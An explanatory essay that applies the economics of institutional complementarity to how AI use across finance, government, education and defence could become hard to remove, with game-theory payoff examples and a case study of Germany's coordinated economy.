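# How Interlocking Institutions Could Entrench AI

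## What institutional complementarity is

In economics and political science, institutional complementarity means that arrangements work better together, so each helps keep the others in place. Economists developed the concept largely to explain why rich countries run their firms, banks and labour markets so differently.

Institutional complementarity matters for artificial intelligence because other people may have built their own work around an AI system, so ending its use may cost more than its user expects. Suppose a ministry wants to stop using an AI system that checks citizens' income records. It can estimate the cost of new software and retraining, but its budget would not account for the banks that approve loans based on the system's instant confirmations, the universities that award grants using the same data, or the contractors that have let go of the staff who used to check files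 by hand.

An *arrangement* is a settled way of doing something in one *domain*, an area with its own actors and rules, such as finance, public administration, education or defence. Its *switching cost* is what the user spends to replace it, including software, retraining and recertification. Its *removal cost* is the switching cost plus the benefits the user gives up and the losses of everyone else who relied on the arrangement. A ministry can drop a supplier (the company), a system (the particular tool) or a function (any use of AI for that task). It may find dropping the supplier fairly easy and dropping the function very hard, especially if it has no *fallback*, meaning people, records and procedures that let it do the task without AI. *Entrenchment* means that an arrangement persists even though the people who live under it would choose another if they could start afresh.

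Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, define institutions as the rules, formal or informal, that people generally follow, whether from conviction, habit or material interest. They call bodies such as banks and schools organisations. Aoki (2003), in *Institutional Complementarities between Organizational Architecture and Corporate Governance*, defines an institution as a shared belief about how people in some domain will keep behaving, which can differ from the statute. He points out that Japan's Commercial Code gives minority shareholders some of the strongest rights anywhere at shareholders' meetings, yet observers do not normally regard Japanese firms as shareholder-controlled. The general expectation that lenders will accept an AI model's output can be an institution, although the model itself is not one by either definition.

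Two institutions are complementary when the presence of one raises the returns to the other. Bread and butter are everyday complements, since people buy less butter when bread gets more expensive. Hall and Soskice give the example of a stock market, which yields higher returns where regulations force companies to disclose more about themselves. They count total returns without considering who receives them, but the distribution matters a good deal for AI. If a bank and a ministry have complementary arrangements, the bank may receive all the extra value from having both, and then the ministry has no reason of its own to protect that value.

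Writers on the subject have used the word more loosely than this. In Crouch, Streeck and colleagues (2005), *Dialogue on 'Institutional complementarity and political economy'*, the sociologist Colin Crouch separates three usages: parts that make up for each other's deficiencies, goods that people want together, such as flour and tomatoes for pizza, and institutions that merely resemble one another. He thinks the last usage is misleading, and it is the one to be careful about when discussing AI. Four domains that all use AI are similar in that respect, but this doesn't show that any of them would lose something if another stopped using it.

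### From the factory to the national economy

The idea comes from the study of firms. A manufacturer earns more from flexible machine tools if it also offers customised products, and the tools in turn make those products more profitable. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call a group of activities complements if doing more of some raises the returns to doing more of the others. They state this condition formally using supermodular functions.

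Milgrom and Roberts used complementarity to explain Japan's economic success. Real national product per head there rose from $1,230 in 1950 to $23,970 in 1990, and foreign companies tried to copy Japanese methods. Those that copied only one or two practices were mostly disappointed, but some that adopted many at once did very well. Milgrom and Roberts argued that each practice worked well in Japan because the others were in place, so a company that copied one alone missed most of the benefit.

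Economists still find complementarities within firms, including for AI. *More than plug and play* (2026) links firms' management practices, particularly those for measuring performance, to their adoption of AI. It finds no relationship between these practices and the adoption of robotics or specialised software.

Aoki (1994), in *The Contingent Governance of Teams*, extended the idea from practices within one firm to institutions in different parts of an economy, where no single manager chooses the whole set. Hall and Soskice (2001) used it to explain why national economies had not converged on one best model. In liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, they argue that firms coordinate mainly through markets and hierarchies. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan, firms rely more on lasting relationships with banks, unions and one another. If institutions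 in different spheres complement each other, countries should cluster, and Hall and Soskice found that they roughly do. Countries with larger stock markets tend to have weaker employment protection. Of the 22 larger developed economies they sorted, they classed six as liberal, ten as coordinated and six as ambiguous.

Hall and Soskice compare how British and German firms respond when a rising currency makes their exports more expensive. British firms tend to pass the increase on to customers and protect their profits, while German firms hold prices, accept lower returns and keep their market share. Hall and Soskice trace the difference to how firms in each country are financed and how easily they can lay off workers. A British firm's access to capital depended on current profits, and it could lay off workers if sales fell. A German firm's access to capital depended less on current profits,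 and it found layoffs difficult. Each firm would have done badly with the other's strategy.

Landini and Pagano (2023) note in *Institutional Complementarity* that the concept is commonly used to explain why institutions resist change and why a new institution placed in an existing system often has unintended results.

### Aoki's example: the team and the main bank

Aoki's own example shows what "raises the returns" means when the two institutions belong to different domains. He starts with a firm that works as a team, where output depends on everyone's effort and no member can see precisely how hard the others are trying.

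Sharing the proceeds does not solve the problem this creates. Say ten people split output equally, and an extra hour of careful work by one of them would add 100 to the total. That person receives 10. If avoiding the fatigue is worth more than 10 to them, they will not work the hour, even though the team as a whole would gain 100. The others reason the same way and output falls, so discipline has to come from outside the team.

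The outside investors cannot supply it, since they cannot observe the firm's output and see only whether it has closed. They therefore entrust the job to one monitor who does observe output at the end of each period. In the Japanese case this was the main bank, the bank with the closest relationship to the firm. What the bank does depends on the result, which Aoki divides into four bands:

| Output | Who has control | Managers and workers get | Investors get | The bank gets | The firm |
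|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Managers and workers | Everything left after fixed payments | Agreed return | Fixed payment | Continues |
| Middling | The bank | Agreed income | Agreed return | Whatever remains | Continues |
| Low | The bank | Agreed income | Agreed return | A loss | Continues, rescued |
| Very low | The bank | Minimum income | Reduced return | A smaller loss | Closes |

In good times the team runs itself and keeps the surplus, which rewards effort. The prospect of closure, the bottom row, deters shirking only if workers would be worse off afterwards. Where most large firms organise work in teams and train people in their own ways, skills are less useful at other firms, so someone whose firm closes has to settle for a worse job. Team production elsewhere in the economy thus makes the bank's threat effective in this firm, which in turn makes team production workable here.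 If dismissed workers could find equally good jobs within a week, the same bank and contracts would not prevent free riding.

A bank loses less by closing a troubled firm than by rescuing it, so it must also earn enough from the relationship to make a rescue worthwhile. If it earns too little, it will close sound firms after a spell of bad luck, but if it earns too much, it will rescue firms that deserve to close, and workers will learn that they have little to fear. Regulation plausibly helped set the level of these earnings. Aoki and Dinc's *Relational Financing as an Institution* lists, among the system's complementary elements, limits on entry into banking, limits on raising money in markets, the tie between bank and firm, and the banks' practice of delegating monitoring to one another.

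Scholars dispute how well Japan fitted the model. Miwa and Ramseyer, in *The Myth of the Main Bank*, deny that main banks monitored firms on behalf of other creditors. If they are right, the logic of the example still holds, but its best-known historical case is weak.

### Four things it resembles

Several other forces also make AI hard to give up, and they call for different remedies.

*Switching costs* are the most familiar. According to Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), they arise when a customer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. A tax office that has tuned its procedures to one company's language model, tested them and trained its staff would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another company's model. It would face the same switching costs even if no bank or school used the system.

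*Network effects* are more closely related to institutional complementarity. Klemperer defines them by complementarity among users of the same good, as when a telephone is worth more because more people have one. The AI equivalent might be a common protocol through which companies' purchasing agents negotiate, which is worth more to each company as others join. Network effects can also be indirect, as when a model with many users attracts more add-on software, which benefits them all. Network effects link adopters of one product, whereas institutional complementarity can link quite different things, such as a ministry's automated checks and a bank's lending rules. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) adds that switching costs give a seller power over the customers it already has, while network effects give it power over other customers as well.

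*Common dependence* means that several domains rely on the same supplier or system. If a bank, a hospital and an army logistics unit all run on one company's model, an outage stops all three, but the bank loses nothing if the hospital drops the model. Having more suppliers would fix common dependence but do little to weaken a complementarity, because a bank that lends on the ministry's instant confirmations needs those confirmations whichever company's model produces them. The two can occur together and are easy to confuse from outside.

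*Sunk investment* is money that nobody can get back. A defence ministry that has paid to train a model on its own archives has spent that money whether it keeps the model or scraps it, so the expense adds nothing to the removal cost. Losing any useful service the model still provides does add to it. Officials may also cling to the model because they dislike admitting waste, which is a political obstacle to removing it.

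A rough test distinguishes complementarity from other causes of entrenchment. If one user could give up the function, with every supplier still in business, and other people's arrangements would work as well as before, then something other than complementarity makes it hard for that user to give it up.

### Complementarity without a designer

Interlocking arrangements are rarely planned. Amable (2015), in *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism*, argues that most complementarities appear only once the institutions already exist, and that people created those institutions at different times for unrelated reasons. His main evidence is Japan, where he attributes the fit between the labour market and the banks largely to chance.

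Wolfgang Streeck gives the history in the dialogue by Crouch and colleagues. In the early twentieth century Japanese employers were short of labour, and to reduce turnover they stopped hiring workers from each other. This made it impossible for workers to quit, and employers later faced company unions that could fight for one major concession in return, protection from dismissal. The main bank system came out of the government's economic development policies after the Second World War. Firms discovered only afterwards that a patient bank helped them keep their promises to workers in bad years.

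Institutions seem to arise by accident, but much of the later fit between them seems to come from deliberate effort. Hall and Soskice think that firms press governments for institutions that suit those already in place, and Crouch stresses how much people adjust institutions to each other once they have them.

AI can therefore become entrenched without anyone intending it, and probably no office will have a list of who has come to rely on what. But the persistence of institutions alone is also weak evidence that they are complementary. In the same dialogue, Peter Hall insists on separating the effects of institutions from the reasons they arose or last, and both Streeck and Amable suspect that real economies contain far more slack than the models allow. *Japan Is Changing* (Gilson and Shishido, 2018) describes the once complementary parts of the Japanese corporate system changing at different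 speeds and in different directions across industries and companies, which should not be possible in a tightly interlocked system.

### AI in four domains at once

If AI enters finance, public administration, education and defence at about the same time, the theory predicts that adoption in one domain should make adoption in the others more attractive, much as Hall and Soskice's countries clustered. Each arrangement should also become harder to remove as the others adapt to it, even if its own user finds it easier to switch. Suppose ministries draft with AI, so schools spend less time on unaided drafting, and the next recruits to the ministries and the army cannot easily work without it. A ministry that then wants to stop drafting with AI has to rebuild a skill it had relied on schools to teach. Replacing one supplier with another of equal quality would leave those links intact and should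 affect the other institutions very little. A body that acts alone should do worse than several that make a *coordinated change*, in which linked arrangements are altered jointly, by agreement or by one authority.

Amable adds that the same links between institutions can spread change as well as block it, because removing one arrangement weakens the case for the next. Strong complementarity could therefore mean that AI is very hard to remove, or that removing it in one place would lead to its removal elsewhere, and the theory does not determine which.

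Little published work tests these ideas on AI specifically. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, draws on Aoki and supermodular games, but to describe how people and AI agents fit together within firms. Badawi and Majzoub (2027), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, apply Hall and Soskice's two types of economy to innovation and jobs. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), research on complementarity and AI has mostly examined what happens inside organisations and much less their surroundings.

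Existing models of AI lock-in rely on mechanisms other than institutional complementarity. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts the economist Brian Arthur's account of increasing returns, in which a technology gains an advantage as it spreads. In its model, each user saves effort by delegating to AI, and past some point unnoticed errors accumulate while people lose the ability to catch them. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models only health care and finds two stable outcomes, one where everyone adopts AI properly and one where everyone adopts it halfway. Neither model includes a second domain whose arrangements would suffer if the first gave up AI. Evidence on that effect has to come from cases where someone removed, or tried to remove, an arrangement that others relied on, and several of the most useful cases predate modern AI.

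## Why removing one arrangement can cost more than replacing it

If a ministry stops using AI to check incomes, banks lose the instant confirmations they rely on for lending. The ministry may also lose a benefit it got from the banks, such as citizens correcting their own records when a loan depended on it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a small model for adding up these losses and working out when they keep an institution from changing its arrangement.

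### Two domains, two stable outcomes

The encyclopedia entry *Institutional Complementarity* credits the standard model to Aoki, who built it on the theory of supermodular games. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) describes these as games in which each player gains more from raising its own choice when the others raise theirs. Arms races and bank runs can work this way. In a bank run, withdrawing money becomes more worthwhile as more depositors withdraw.

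Aoki's model has two domains, and the people in each take the other's arrangement as given. Say a ministry chooses between checking incomes with AI (A1) and with staff (A2), while banks choose between lending on the ministry's instant confirmations (B1) and examining applicants' papers themselves (B2). If u stands for what the ministry gets, its choice complements the banks' choice when

u(A1, B1) − u(A2, B1) > u(A1, B2) − u(A2, B2)

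The left side is the ministry's gain from using AI instead of staff when banks lend on confirmations. The right side is its gain from the same choice when banks examine papers. A matching condition applies to the banks, whose payoff is v:

v(B1, A1) − v(B2, A1) > v(B1, A2) − v(B2, A2)

Aoki drew the same comparison in *Two Types of Linkages*, a slide from RIETI, the Japanese policy institute he headed. He noted that the definition works even when the players' preferences differ. For choices that vary smoothly, such as the share of files that AI checks, the condition is that the marginal return to one choice does not fall as the other increases.

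Some arbitrary numbers show what follows. In each cell the ministry's payoff comes first and the banks' second.

| | Banks lend on confirmations (B1) | Banks examine papers (B2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry checks with AI (A1) | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Ministry checks with staff (A2) | 4, 2 | 7, 7 |

If the banks lend on confirmations, the ministry gains 1 by using AI. If they examine papers, it loses 5 by using AI. The condition therefore holds, and there are two stable outcomes, (A1, B1) and (A2, B2). Each is a Nash equilibrium, because a side that moves alone ends up worse off. Both sides prefer the outcome that gives them 7 to the one that gives them 5, but a ministry that gives up AI on its own drops from 5 to 4. Which outcome a country gets depends on where it started.

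Complementarity can exist without trapping anybody, because it depends on how each choice changes the gain from the other, not on the payoff levels. Suppose staff checks were worth 6 to the ministry even without the banks' help and 9 with it. The two choices would still be complementary, but the ministry would use staff whatever the banks did, the banks would follow, and only one stable outcome would remain.

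### Four domains on AI

The losses grow with the number of domains. Suppose finance, public administration, education and defence can each use either an AI arrangement or one without AI. On its own, the AI arrangement is worth 2 to a domain and the alternative is worth 4. Either arrangement is worth 3 more for each other domain that uses the same kind. Switching away from AI subtracts 1.

If the domains had no links, each would leave, since it would get 4 − 1 = 3 by leaving and only 2 by staying. With the links, and with all four on AI, each gets 2 + 3 × 3 = 11. A domain that leaves on its own gets 3, so it loses 8. The other three each lose a partner and drop from 11 to 8, a combined loss of 9, which brings the total loss to 17.

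The removal cost of 17 includes a switching cost of 1. The user also loses 7, because its benefits fall from 11 to 4 when it moves to the alternative, and other domains lose the remaining 9. A domain that only replaced its AI supplier with an equally good one would keep all its links, so its cost would be about 1. An official who used the cost of changing supplier to estimate the cost of ending the function would underestimate it by a factor of 17. Including the domain's own lost benefits would still leave out more than half of the total.

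If all four leave together, each gets 4 + 9 − 1 = 12, which is better than 11. The totals for the stages in between look like this:

| Domains that have left | Each domain still on AI gets | Each domain that has left gets | All four together get | Gain or loss to the next domain if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | – | 44 | −8 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 27 | −2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 22 | +4 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 29 | +10 |
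| 4 | – | 12 | 48 | – |

Every domain would be better off if they all left, but none has a reason to go first. This is entrenchment in the strict sense, and it happens even though nobody in the example prefers AI, profits from the delay or misunderstands the situation.

Milgrom and Roberts state in their essay on Japan that, with complements, the gain from changing everything at once is at least as large as the sum of the gains from changing each thing separately, and that the joint change can produce a gain even when every separate change produces a loss. In the example, each of the four changes loses 17 when made alone from the starting point, for a total loss of 68, but making all four together gains 4.

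This makes it hard to find out by trial whether life without AI would be better. A pilot scheme in one ministry would record a fall from 11 to 3, and the alternative would seem to have failed. The measurement would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence of what would happen if the banks and schools changed as well. Taniguchi (2025), in *Understanding Masahiko Aoki's comparative institutional analysis*, makes the same point more abstractly, describing Aoki's systems of institutions as local optima, meaning that no small change improves on them although a very different arrangement might.

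Reform in stages has the same problem. Milgrom and Roberts note that a reformer who cannot change everything at once may first see results get worse and then abandon the plan. Suppose the payoffs in the example recur every year, but the switching cost applies only once. After its first year, the lone leaver gets 4 a year. If it went back to AI, it would get 10 in the first year, after a switching cost of 1, and 11 a year after that, so it will probably go back. Waiting does not help, because the loss recurs every year until its partners leave AI too.

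Some statistical evidence from real economies supports effects of this kind. In *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, Hall and Gingerich (2009) built indices of how firms coordinate in labour relations and in corporate governance, and estimated how the two together affected growth rates in developed economies. They concluded that the interactions between spheres were strong enough that a reform in one could not be assessed accurately without considering the others. By their argument, a labour market reform may produce poor results if corporate governance stays the same. Their evidence covers whole economies over decades, so it makes the mechanism more plausible but doesn't measure the strength of any particular link.

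### What coordination can do

A *coordinated change* is worth 4 in total here, or 1 for each domain. No domain can safely promise to leave unconditionally, but each can safely promise to leave if the other three do, because it would then get 12 instead of 11. Four such promises are enough to bring about the change, provided that each domain believes the others will keep theirs.

One body with authority over several domains would not need the promises. A government that ran public administration, education and defence together could move all three off AI, and their combined payoff would fall from 33 to 27 until finance responded. Finance would then be alone on AI with a payoff of 2 and could get 12 by following, so it would probably follow quickly.

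In his slide, Aoki uses "linked games" for cases where the same players choose across several domains at once, and "institutional complementarity" for cases where people in one domain treat the other's arrangement as fixed. Governments fall somewhere in between. They have formal authority over both schools and armies, but a defence ministry and an education ministry with separate budgets and ministers may each treat the other's choices as fixed.

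### The tipping point

The last column of the four-domain table changes sign after the second departure. A third domain then gets 5 if it stays on AI, with only one partner left, and 9 if it leaves. Once it has left, the fourth gets 2 if it stays and 12 if it leaves. Two departures are therefore enough to bring about the rest, because the links between domains that had favored staying now favor leaving.

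*Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), a survey of the field, sets out the general result. If everyone's best response to the starting point lies in the same direction, a supermodular game moves in that direction, without reversing, until it reaches a stable outcome. This holds for many ways people might adapt to one another, including quite short-sighted ones. Each domain needs only to respond to which others have left, not to foresee the whole sequence.

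A domain may leave because it expects others to leave, even if none has left yet. Suppose each domain has to decide before it sees what the others do, and cares only about its average payoff. It should leave if it thinks each of the other three will leave with a probability above four in nine. A credible announcement, a scandal or a bad year could raise that estimate above the threshold even if the arrangements themselves had barely changed.

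Aoki described a similar loss of confidence in *Japan in the Process of Institutional Change*, a January 2002 RIETI essay. He dated the start of an institutional crisis in Japan to the early 1990s, after which nobody could take main-bank rescues, employment until retirement or single-party government for granted. He also warned that new rules do not automatically follow the end of the old ones, because people's expectations have to converge again, which can take years. The four-domain example leaves out this transition because its domains always have a ready alternative.

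Links also change how a system responds to slow decline. Suppose the AI arrangements get steadily worse in every domain, through rising prices or accumulating errors, so that AI's stand-alone value falls below 2. A domain that leaves alone gets 3, while a domain that stays gets 9 from its links plus AI's stand-alone value. No domain leaves until that value falls below −6, when AI does considerable harm by itself. Then all four leave, one right after another. An observer would see years of stability followed by a sudden collapse, and might look for a dramatic cause that did not exist. Milgrom and Roberts describe the mechanism as a multiplier, in which a change in one choice changes the returns to the others, and their response feeds back into the first.

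After the collapse, the links protect the alternative as firmly as they once protected AI. Each domain now gets 13 because its switching cost is in the past, so a single domain would return to AI only if AI were worth more than 14 on its own.

That symmetry raises an objection to the example. If the four domains had been using a well-linked alternative from the start, they would never have adopted AI with a stand-alone worth of 2. So anyone who says that AI has become entrenched needs to explain how it was adopted. Perhaps each domain adopted AI for its own reasons, such as a shortage of staff, when neither AI nor the older methods had strong links, and other people built on it afterwards. This fits Amable's view that most complementarities appear only once the institutions exist. Or AI may have been better than anything else when it arrived, and the alternative improved later. If neither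 explanation holds, AI may persist simply because its users get more from it.

### When the result fails

Some modest changes to the numbers undo these conclusions. If each link to a partner is worth L instead of 3, a domain that leaves alone gains 1 − 3L, so it is trapped only when L is greater than one third. With L at one quarter, the first domain to leave moves from 2.75 to 3. The second gains more than the first did, so domains leave AI one after another without coordinating.

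Even when links are weak, a domain that leaves can harm the others without taking that harm into account. At a link strength of one quarter, the first domain to leave gains 0.25 and the other three lose 0.75 between them, so the four together lose 0.5 at first, though later departures more than make up for this. Between one third and 1, no domain will choose to leave first, but if one did, the others would follow. Above 1, two must leave before the others will. Stronger links make leaving first worse for the domain that does it, and they also raise the number that must leave before the rest follow.

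A more consequential assumption is that the alternative gains as much as AI does from being used in several domains. Suppose instead that the alternative is worth 4 no matter who else uses it. A domain that leaves alone still loses 8, the others still lose 9, and the removal cost is still 17. But if all four leave together, each now gets 3 instead of 11. The domains would choose AI again if they could start over. AI is hard to remove in this case because it is valuable when the domains use it together, and a coordinated change would make things worse. A large removal cost is therefore not evidence of entrenchment by itself, even if it falls heavily on other people.

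Leaving together beats staying only if each link between users of the alternative is worth more than about 2.67, nearly as much as the 3 for each link between users of AI. Whether work without AI has links that strong will vary by task. Schools that teach unaided drafting and offices that hire people who can draft support each other, but a clerk who checks a paper file by hand may produce nothing that a bank or a school can use.

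The alternative might also be compatible with what the others already do. If the ministry's staff could issue the same instant confirmations as the AI system, the banks would lose nothing, and the ministry would get 4 + 9 − 1 = 12 if it left without the others. The banks need a prompt, reliable answer, but it doesn't have to come from AI. If a *fallback* can provide that answer, the ministry can leave without anyone's agreement. Milgrom and Roberts caution that reducing a choice to two options can leave out an important alternative and invalidate the analysis. A compatible fallback is the kind of alternative that a two-column table leaves out.

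Links may run in only one direction. Banks, schools and the army could benefit greatly from the ministry's confirmations while the ministry gets nothing from their reliance. It would then gain 1 by leaving, and the others would lose 9. Nothing keeps the ministry from leaving, so the arrangement is not entrenched, but removing it would still do a lot of damage. Someone who looked only at the ministry's reluctance to leave would miss that damage.

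The domains may also disagree about which outcome is better. Suppose AI on its own is worth 8 to finance and 2 to each of the other three domains. Finance gets 17 if all four use AI and 12 if all four leave it, so leaving would lose finance 5, while the other three would gain 1 each. If those three left anyway, finance would get only 8 by staying, and would reluctantly follow them. Milgrom and Roberts found a similar conflict in models of technology adoption in their 1990 article, where the outcome with the widest adoption is best for the people the old technology served badly and worst for those it served well. Whether an arrangement persists in such a case depends on who has the power to insist on their preferred outcome, so calling its persistence a coordination failure would be misleading.

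Vives and Vravosinos point out that complementarity has little predictive power unless the theorist adds further structure. Whether a game shows complementarity depends on which choices the analyst labels as higher and lower, and someone who already knows the outcome can usually find labels that fit. Histories of long-lived arrangements have the same problem, since almost anything that lasted can be described afterwards as part of an interlocking whole. Analysts can guard against this by deciding in advance what would count as evidence of interlocking.

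### Five questions for the cases

1. What did the user pay? In the worked example the user bears 8 of the 17, and only 1 of that is the switching cost. If nearly all of a real user's bill was for software, retraining and recertification, ordinary switching costs explain the difficulty and there is no need for a theory of institutions.

2. What did others have to change? This is the most direct evidence of complementarity. Four domains have twelve possible links, counting each direction separately, and an investigator can look at them one at a time. Lenders who had to rewrite their rules or schools that had to bring back a subject would show that a link existed. General complaints about disruption would not show much, and the complaints of people who merely used the same supplier would point to *common dependence*.

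3. Who could coordinate? If one body had authority over all the linked arrangements and still left them in place, a failure of coordination is a poor explanation, and it becomes more likely that the body preferred things as they were. If nobody had such authority, the theory predicts that attempts to leave alone will fail or reverse, and that an agreement among several users will do better.

4. Did the user remove a supplier, a system or the function? An easy change of supplier says almost nothing about how hard it would be to give up AI for the task, and a painful one doesn't prove that the function is entrenched.

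5. Which rival explanation fits? The arrangement may simply be a better product, in which case its users would choose it again even if everyone could move together. Lobbying may protect it, and then it should become vulnerable when its defenders lose influence, whether or not anyone else has adapted. Lobbying and complementarity can also occur together, since Hall and Gingerich expect complementarities to give rise to a politics of institutional defence. A law may require the arrangement, and if so a change in the law should end it at little cost to other domains. Or its operators may have concealed its faults, so that it lasts until someone exposes them and then goes quickly. A sudden end also fits a system past its tipping point, and the way to tell the two apart is to see whether other people's arrangements had to change along with it.

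## Germany: interlocking institutions that came apart

For several decades after the Second World War, German banks, employers, unions and training schemes seemed to fit together so well that scholars made Germany their standard example of a coordinated market economy. The case is useful because researchers have estimated the benefits of such a fit, and because much of the system later weakened anyway.

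### How the parts supported one another

Hall and Gingerich explain why German firms depended less than British ones on current profits for access to capital. The firms owned shares in one another and exchanged private information through these networks, so each could borrow on its reputation and get through a bad year without mass layoffs. Workers therefore had reason to believe a firm's promise of long-term employment. Strong unions and employment law backed up the promise, as did works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in dealings with management.

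Long job tenure made it sensible for young workers to learn skills that only one industry uses. Firms had reason to teach these skills because unions and employers' associations set wages for the whole industry, which made it hard for a rival that trained nobody to lure away their apprentices with higher pay. The same associations supervised the training. Skilled, secure workers suited firms that made high-quality goods in modest volumes, and those firms rewarded patient investors.

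The legal scholar Mark Roe explained part of this pattern differently, as Gregory Jackson recounts in the dialogue by Crouch and colleagues. German law gave employees seats on the supervisory boards of large firms, a system known as co-determination. Roe argued that this split the boards and weakened their control over managers, so shareholders wanted one dominant owner as a counterweight. On his account, concentrated ownership and employee power reinforce each other, but this combination protects shareholders and may not benefit the economy as a whole.

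### What the fit was worth

Hall and Gingerich tested whether countries with matched institutions grow faster. They scored 20 rich countries from 0 to 1 on how far firms rely on lasting relationships instead of competitive markets, once for corporate governance (how owners finance and control firms) and once for labour relations. The corporate governance score combines the legal rights of ordinary shareholders, the share of sampled firms without a controlling owner, and the stock market's size relative to the economy. The labour relations score combines the share of employees who have held their job for less than a year with two ratings of how far unions and employers coordinate wages. The United States scored 0 on both and Austria scored 1, while Germany scored 0.95 for corporate governance and 0.92 for labour relations.

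They then estimated how the two scores, and the two multiplied together, affected yearly growth in income per head from 1971 to 1997, allowing for other influences such as initial wealth, inflation and international demand. The coefficient on the product, known as the interaction term, measures how much more one kind of coordination helps growth when the other is present. It was positive in all four versions of the model, at between 2.73 and 4.00 percentage points. Three of the estimates were significant at the 5% level and the fourth at the 10% level. The version with the largest estimate predicts these growth rates for four extreme cases, with everything else at its average:

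| | Corporate governance through markets (0) | Corporate governance through relationships (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour relations through markets (0) | 2.99% | 0.61% |
| Labour relations through coordination (1) | 1.21% | 2.83% |

Coordinated corporate governance adds 1.62 percentage points to growth where labour relations are also coordinated and subtracts 2.38 where they are not. The difference between these effects, 4.00, is the interaction term, the same comparison that defined complementarity in the game between the ministry and the banks. The same trap appears in the table. A country in the bottom right cell would fall to 1.21% growth if it opened only its financial markets and to 0.61% if it freed only its labour market, but it would reach 2.99% if it did both.

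These predictions are less reliable than they look, mainly because no country actually falls in either of the two mismatched cells. No country with a labour score below 0.3 scored above 0.47 for corporate governance, and no country with a corporate governance score below 0.3 scored above 0.09 for labour. The figures of 0.61% and 1.21% are therefore extrapolations, yet they matter most for predicting what happens when a country changes only one institution.

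Hall and Gingerich also kept each country's scores constant, using institutions measured mostly in the early 1990s to explain growth from 1971 onwards. They therefore could not use fixed effects, the usual method for removing lasting differences between countries. If countries with matched institutions also had some other permanent advantage, its effect on growth could be counted as complementarity. The 538 yearly observations cover only 20 sets of institutions.

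The result held in most versions when Hall and Gingerich left out doubtful cases. But in one of the versions with the most controls, the interaction term lost its statistical significance when they left out either Denmark or Italy. The coefficients behind the table imply that coordinated corporate governance helps growth only where the labour score is above about 0.6. Scholars usually class Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland as coordinated, yet all five score between 0.48 and 0.59. Hall and Gingerich suspect that their data understate labour coordination in Belgium and the Netherlands.

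Other scholars doubted the wider conclusion. In a 2006 study, Lane Kenworthy, whose index of wage coordination Hall and Gingerich used as a check, found no support for the claim that countries with consistent institutions perform better. Crouch pointed out that Austria, the Netherlands and Switzerland would count among the world's most successful economies of the period on some measures other than growth. He also suspected that broad scores miss small features that offset a system's weaknesses, such as Germany's widely recognised skill qualifications, which help workers change employers in a labour market where few do.

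The regression is moderate evidence that countries with matched institutions grew faster. It cannot show that a particular country would have grown more slowly after changing one of its institutions, and it does not test whether the fit between institutions kept them in place. Hall and Gingerich also tested whether the interaction had weakened over time. In one version, the estimated interaction was 4.59 for 1971–84 and 4.07 for 1985–97, a difference well within the margin of error. By this measure, the links between institutions were about as strong as before in the years when the German system began to loosen.

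### What came apart

Wolfgang Streeck's book *Re-Forming Capitalism* (2009) gives the fullest account of the loosening. It follows collective bargaining, unions and business associations, social policy, public finance and corporate governance over about two decades. Hall's review, also titled *Re-Forming Capitalism* (2009), cites some of its figures. Union membership fell from 30% of the workforce to about 20% in the decade after 1992. The share of employees covered by industry-wide agreements fell from 72% in 1995 to 57% in 2006. Smaller firms left the employers' associations and negotiated with their own works councils instead.

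The ties between finance and industry also weakened as large banks turned from German manufacturers to global markets. Parliament passed capital-market reforms that helped break up the network of banks and firms known as Deutschland AG, or Germany Inc. The share of chief executives at the fifty largest firms who had worked in the public sector fell from a quarter in 1990 to about 9% by the time of Streeck's book. A second labour market of part-time jobs with little security grew up beside the protected industrial workforce.

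Much of the German system survived. Hall notes that coverage of 57% was still high by international standards, and that workers in the core of the economy kept strong protection against dismissal. Many observers expected a wave of hostile takeovers after the British company Vodafone bought the industrial group Mannesmann in 2000, but it had not happened by 2009.

If the German system had been a stable equilibrium, one might expect unions, large firms or the government to have noticed the losses from each departure and acted to restore what was missing. Streeck found many causal connections between the sectors but no such reaction. Germany grew slowly from the mid-1990s, which fits Hall and Gingerich's prediction for a country that changes some institutions and keeps others, although slow growth has many possible causes. Even if the changes did cause losses, the old arrangements did not return.

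One likely reason is that those who left bore little of the resulting harm. A small engineering firm that quit its association could immediately settle wages to suit itself, while the harm fell on the association and its remaining members. The growth rates in the table describe what a whole economy gains from matched institutions, but firms are not run to raise national growth. Streeck had made a related point in the 2005 dialogue, that different elites control different institutions and have their own ideas about which one should adapt.

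### How links can spread decline

Amable (2010), in *On Wolfgang Streeck Re-Forming Capitalism*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same history. He argues that the complementarities that once strengthened the German model later helped weaken it, which he calls "institutional complementarity in reverse".

Streeck's account of public finance shows how this might work. Firms shed workers and the state compensated them, which raised social spending. Higher contributions made labour more expensive, so firms had reason to shed more workers. Amable thinks Streeck puts too much weight on labour costs and instead proposes a loop that runs through demand. Low wages reduce both consumer spending and social contributions, growth slows, public deficits rise, and the country, now dependent on exports, comes under pressure to hold wages down further. He points out that productivity per worker in Germany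 rose by more than 10% between 1996 and 2008 while real wages fell by 5%. The two loops imply opposite policies, but in both, each round of decline leads to the next.

Amable reads Streeck's evidence as showing that most of the other sectors had weakened before corporate governance changed. On this reading, finance did not upset an otherwise healthy system, although Hall and Soskice had suspected that financial deregulation might unravel coordinated economies. Amable adds that reforms meant to make the model sustainable undermined it, and that change sped up after passing a certain threshold, much like the tipping point in the four-domain example.

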